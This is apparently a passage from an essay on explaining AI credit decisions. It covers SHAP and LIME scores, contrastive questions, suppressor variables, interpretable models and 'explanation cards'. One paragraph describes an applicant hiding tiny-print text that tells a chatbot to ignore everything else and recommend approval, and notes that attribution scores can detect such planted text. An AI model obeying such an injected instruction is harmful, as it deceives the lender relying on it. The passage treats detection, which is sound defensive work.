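People may not benefit as much. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about a text. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw highlighted words or written explanations, and others saw neither. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, perhaps because a helpful-looking explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The study didn't test ContextCite, and its highlights came from people and older scoring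 methods.

Scores can also reveal instructions hidden in a document. An applicant might use a line of tiny print to tell the chatbot to ignore everything else and recommend approval. In tests of two kinds of planted instruction, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

*MaxShapley* (2025) proposes scores that AI search engines could use to share credit among the websites behind an answer. It compares these scores with people's judgements of which sources are relevant and with full Shapley values. Human judgements and Shapley values can disagree about a source, because a relevant page earns little Shapley credit if the model could have answered without it.

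The bank can test a single suspicious item, such as Ben's postcode, without scoring the whole file. It can run the chatbot several times with and without the postcode and compare the recommendations. If the recommendation changes, the bank has evidence that the postcode mattered, even if the chatbot never mentions it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using this kind of check alongside a model's own statements when the stakes are high.

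## What would a feature score have to do to give understanding?

A sceptic could argue that Ana can't understand her rejection from feature scores alone:

1. To understand a decision, a person has to grasp how the outcome depends on the inputs.
2. A list of feature scores compresses that dependence into one number per feature.
3. Models that respond differently to the inputs can produce the same list.
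4. So the list alone doesn't give understanding.

This argument doesn't assume any error in the scores, so it applies to exact SHAP scores as well as to rough estimates.

### Two lenders with the same scores

Suppose two lenders estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from only two features, a stable income and a clean payment record. Both approve anyone whose estimated chance is at least 40%. The four combinations of having or lacking these features are equally common, and Ana has neither feature.

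| Stable income | Clean record | Strict lender's estimate | Lenient lender's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 30% | 30% |
| yes | no | 30% | 50% |
| no | yes | 30% | 50% |
| yes | yes | 90% | 50% |

Both lenders have an average estimate of 45% and give Ana 30%, so SHAP divides −15 percentage points between her two features. At the strict lender, fixing her income lowers the average by 15 points if it is fixed before her payment record and by 0 if it is fixed after. At the lenient lender, it lowers the average by 5 points if fixed first and 10 if fixed second. SHAP averages over the two orders, so her income and payment record each score −7.5 at both lenders.

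The two lists are identical, but if Ana finds a steady job, the lenient lender will approve her and the strict lender's estimate won't change.

LIME's scores would distinguish these two lenders, but not every pair. If LIME weights all four combinations equally, it gives each feature a score of 20 points both for a lender with estimates of 30%, 50%, 50% and 70% and for one with estimates of 30%, 30%, 30% and 70%.

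More examples are easy to find. A model with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 outputs, one for each combination. Ana's result and her ten scores give only 11 equations for those outputs, even to someone who knows how common each combination is. Training tends to produce fairly regular models, so real models vary less than this suggests, but the third premise is clearly true.

### How much does Ana need to grasp?

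The first premise depends on what understanding is. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers need an account of what it means to understand a model or a decision, because otherwise their methods have no well-defined goal.

According to Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, an explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regular ways that changing one thing changes another. A person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the information it contains. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also define understanding in terms of abilities.

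Ana's two scores don't meet this standard, because she can't use them to work out what effect a steady job would have. Fleisher's account allows other ways of understanding, but being able to work out such effects seems central to what a rejected applicant wants.

However, the first premise is too strong if it means that Ana must grasp everything about how the model responds. As Fleisher points out, understanding comes in degrees. A layperson who learns that heat and drought are making wildfires more common understands something about the fires, though less than a climate scientist does. Similarly, Ana learns that both features counted equally against her.

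She may also have a narrower question, of the form "why this rather than that?" *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other and concludes that why-questions are contrastive in this way, even if the person asking doesn't mention the alternative. Its other three main conclusions are that people select a few causes in a biased way, that explanations are social, and that causal links matter more than probabilities. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) adds that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the answer only has to cover the difference between two cases.

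A contrast may not solve Ana's problem, though. Suppose she asks why she was rejected when a neighbour with a stable income and a clean record was approved. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the neighbour is the whole reference population, each of Ana's features scores −1/2 at both lenders, so she still can't tell whether one change would be enough.

Ana would learn more by asking about another neighbour, who has a stable income but a bad record. The lenient lender approved him, and since he differs from Ana only in income, her income gets the full −1. The strict lender rejected him too, so a stable income alone isn't enough for that lender. Comparing Ana with someone who differs in only one feature is the same as asking what would happen if she changed that feature.

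The social side of explanation matters partly because Ana can ask a loan officer another question when the first answer doesn't help, which a printed list doesn't allow. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that counterfactual explanations fit Miller's findings well because they are selective and point to a different outcome.

### Can a simplified explanation be good enough?

The second premise, that scores compress the model's behaviour, is true. But it is little help in deciding whether scores give understanding, because any explanation of a complicated model that a person can follow has to leave things out.

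Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models must be wrong. Fleisher reconstructs a more careful version of this objection, in which a method like LIME probably doesn't provide much understanding because it builds a second model that works differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts that the second model has both defects but denies that the conclusion follows, because many good scientific models have them too.

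The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, treats the molecules as if they didn't interact. Biologists use a model with an infinite population of asexually reproducing bats to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. They can help people understand a complex system by simplifying the model, marking what doesn't matter, or isolating one pattern. LIME simplifies in similar ways when it fits a linear model, sets the weights of minor features to zero and concentrates on cases close to the original. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin by pointing to idealization in science, and tries to distinguish idealizations from deceptive explanations.

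Fleisher's reply successfully answers the claim that an explanation must match the model perfectly, but it helps Ana less. As Fleisher says, the limits of the ideal gas law are well understood, so a student can learn when not to use it. Ana's list doesn't come with an account of its limits. Her SHAP scores also aren't idealizations in the relevant sense, because they are exact, but they don't show how her features combine.

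Fleisher also admits that existing methods may often lack good support, since they disagree with each other and people can manipulate them. He concludes only that there is no reason in principle to give up on them.

Unlike biologists, who can't rerun the evolution of bats, a bank can run its model on as many altered applications as it likes. It can therefore check whether a simplified explanation correctly predicts what would happen if Ana found a job. A bank that hasn't checked this can't defend the simplification by comparing its explanation to a scientific model.

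### Understanding the model or understanding borrowers

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists use a model to understand the world, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of people occupy a grid and move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. To learn whether they did, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences, which came years later and was limited. They didn't need to know what programming language the simulation used, or even whether it ran on a computer.

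In the same way, a bank's economists could learn something from an opaque model about why borrowers default, if other evidence supported the patterns it found. But Ana is asking about the model itself, and Sullivan accepts that people need to know how a model works when that is what they want explained. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) adds that people need more transparency from a model when mistakes would do more harm. Sullivan's view therefore gives scientists a reason to use opaque models but doesn't answer the sceptic about Ana's list.

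People can make serious mistakes if they treat a score as an answer to both kinds of question. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* using suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome by themselves but help a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model might still need a patient's age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

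A lender could face the same situation. Suppose repayment depends on salary, but the lender sees only an applicant's total monthly deposits and how much of that total was gifts from relatives. The gifts have nothing to do with salary or repayment, so the best model subtracts them from the total.

| | Applicant | Average | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | $3,500 | $3,200 | +$300 |
| Gifts | $500 | $200 | −$300 |
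| Estimated salary | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

The −$300 cancels out the gifts counted in the applicant's deposits, though she might take it to mean that the lender disapproves of gifts. If her aunt gave her another $100, her deposits and gifts would both rise by $100 and her estimated salary would stay the same.

The score is still useful for checking her file. If the lender had recorded a gift that she never received, correcting the error would raise her estimate. The score is misleading only when read as evidence about who repays or as advice to refuse gifts.

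Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all treat suppressor variables as important. An auditor who finds a high score for sex or race therefore can't immediately conclude that the model treats that group worse. The model might be using the feature to remove its influence from another one. She would have to investigate further, but the score would at least give her a reason to.

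### Should lenders use models that people can read?

Rudin would avoid much of this difficulty by having lenders use interpretable models. Ana could see from the strict lender's four-row table that she needs both features, which she can't learn from her scores.

The main objection is that interpretable models might be less accurate. Rudin's evidence that simple models do about as well on structured data weakens this objection for lenders. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning challenge as a case where a simple algorithm did as well as a more complicated one. Participants had to predict credit risk using the FICO data that Bertossi and colleagues later studied.

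One challenge can't show that this is always true in lending, and the argument is weaker for other tasks. Fleisher notes that many developers see a significant advantage for deep neural networks in recognizing images, translating and playing games. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept post-hoc methods for large language models, so the current disagreement is mostly about tasks like lending.

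Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (a survey with the same title as Molnar's textbook), discuss a strict rule Rudin had proposed, under which nobody could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. They expect this would rule out black boxes for most such decisions. It probably would, partly because proving that no such model exists is very hard. It would be more reasonable to ask a bank to make a serious attempt at building an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the black box.

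Even a small loss of accuracy matters. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and an interpretable model is half a percentage point less accurate, it makes 500 more mistakes a year. Whether that is worth it depends on how many mistakes people could find and correct because they could read the model. I know of no good general answer, and lenders would have to measure both the added mistakes and the corrected ones.

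It also isn't obvious which models count as interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without showing this. Transparency itself can mean several things:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
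- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training method behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

A linear model with thousands of features fails the first test, and Lipton argues that it could be less transparent than a small neural network. A linear model can also fail the second test if its developers had to build complicated features to make it accurate. Even intuitive weights can change depending on which other features the model includes. For instance, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

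Haufe and colleagues make a related objection to Rudin. The lender that subtracts gifts uses a linear model with two coefficients. Anybody can read them, but people could still misunderstand why the coefficient for gifts is negative. An interpretable model lets Ana see what the lender does with her data, but she may need to know more about borrowers to understand why.

### Deciding what an explanation is for

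The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal, because the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Like Górski, Krishnan distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. Freiesleben and König (2023) endorse this distinction in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similarly practical view of medicine, where opacity is a problem if it stops people from making sure that a model works for new patients or from helping doctors use it to make good decisions. One alternative to explaining a model is to rely on evidence that it works well. This makes sense for a bank supervisor, who can test accuracy and fairness directly, but less sense for Ana, who wants to know why she didn't get a loan and may have a legal right to be told.

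Freiesleben and König think every explanation method should start with at least one purpose, and that researchers should then test whether the method serves it. Purposes can conflict. Age, for example, is no use in advice to Ben but could be central to a discrimination complaint. Freiesleben and König also want researchers to say when people can interpret a method's results clearly and what high, negative and near-zero values mean.

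They consider it a misconception that methods such as SHAP can be "wrong", because SHAP correctly computes the quantity it defines and the mistakes come from people reading something else into it. Haufe and colleagues warn that if a method has no goal apart from its own procedure, nothing could count against it, and they complain that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight. The two positions are compatible, since once a purpose is stated, SHAP can be the wrong quantity for it even when computed correctly.

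Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem. They would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Improvements such as greater robustness would come last.

Haufe and colleagues offer one formal criterion, that a feature should get a significant score only if it has a statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. This suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease. But it would be a bad criterion for Ana if a badly trained model had rejected her because of something unrelated to repayment, since she would need to find that out. Haufe and colleagues accept that different questions need different criteria.

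Few researchers work this way yet. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included user studies. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of answers. The researchers also surveyed people who had used explanations, and 44.1% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality.

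One objection is that explainability might succeed before anyone has a good theory of it, as deep learning did. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their models getting more accurate, whereas explainability researchers have no comparable sign of progress. This seems right, given how often explanation methods disagree.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) suggests that an explanation is robust only if different methods with the same goal produce consistent results. But methods that agree can still mislead, as SHAP and LIME could about the applicant's gifts.

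*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) goes further and builds the tests into its definition of an explanation. The information must be provably correct and must measurably help a particular group understand a particular thing, in a given context and for a given goal. Under this definition, a bank couldn't call its SHAP scores an explanation until it had tested them on people like Ana.

### When a score is informative

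A third lender shows what could make Ana's list useful. It starts from an estimate of 30% and adds 15 percentage points for a stable income and 15 for a clean record. Its average estimate is also 45%, and Ana's scores are again both −7.5.

This time, suppose the lender tells her that the features add up and that half of all applicants have a stable income. In an additive model, a feature's scores average zero over the population, so if lacking a stable income scores −7.5, having one must score +7.5. She can work out that a stable income would raise her estimate by 15 points to 45%, which is enough for a loan. She can now answer her question from the same two numbers because she knows what kind of model produced them.

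Few complex models are exactly additive, but many might be nearly so for people similar to Ana. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, prove a result that lets a lender check this. Take a group of similar applicants and measure how much each feature's SHAP score varies among people with the same value for that feature. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the real one within that group, with a mean squared error of at most

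d² × ε

Suppose the scores typically vary by one percentage point, so ε is 0.01², or 0.0001. With three features, the additive model's typical error is at most 3 points, which would be good enough for most purposes. With twenty features, the bound rises to 20 points, though the actual error could be much smaller.

Günther and colleagues want companies to attach this kind of information to explanations as "explanation cards". They illustrate the need with a model that predicts heart disease, in which a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP score of −0.22 and a 53-year-old's has a score of about zero. These scores don't establish that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient if he were older, though a doctor would naturally think so. In another of their examples, the age scores rise with age among similar patients, but the prediction for one patient falls when only his age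 increases. The scores of his other features also change, which a plot of the age scores doesn't show.

Their card for doctors shows the scores of the 50 most similar patients, along with the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies. If these changes are far apart, the doctor knows not to use the plot to judge the effect of age. A card for a rejected borrower in their German credit data includes advice to save 100 Deutschmarks and a warning that this will work only if the borrower doesn't open a checking account. Few people would have guessed that condition, and without the warning a borrower could follow the advice and still be rejected.

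A sceptic and a defender of feature scores could probably both accept a score on these conditions:

- The lender says what question the score answers and whom it compares the applicant with.
- The score measures the right quantity for that question, and the lender has checked any approximation.
- The lender says which changes and which similar cases the score is a reliable guide to, and how large the errors could be.
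- Tests show that the intended readers can use it to answer the question correctly.

The defender can keep a simplified explanation, and the sceptic gets evidence that people can use it. The third lender could meet the first three conditions by telling Ana: "Compared with our average applicant, your lack of a stable income lowered your estimate by 7.5 points. If you had a stable income and the same payment record, your estimate would rise by 15 points and we would approve you."

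The strict lender could meet the first two conditions with the same score, but it would have to add that a stable income alone would change nothing. The score would then add very little, and the table would be more useful to Ana.
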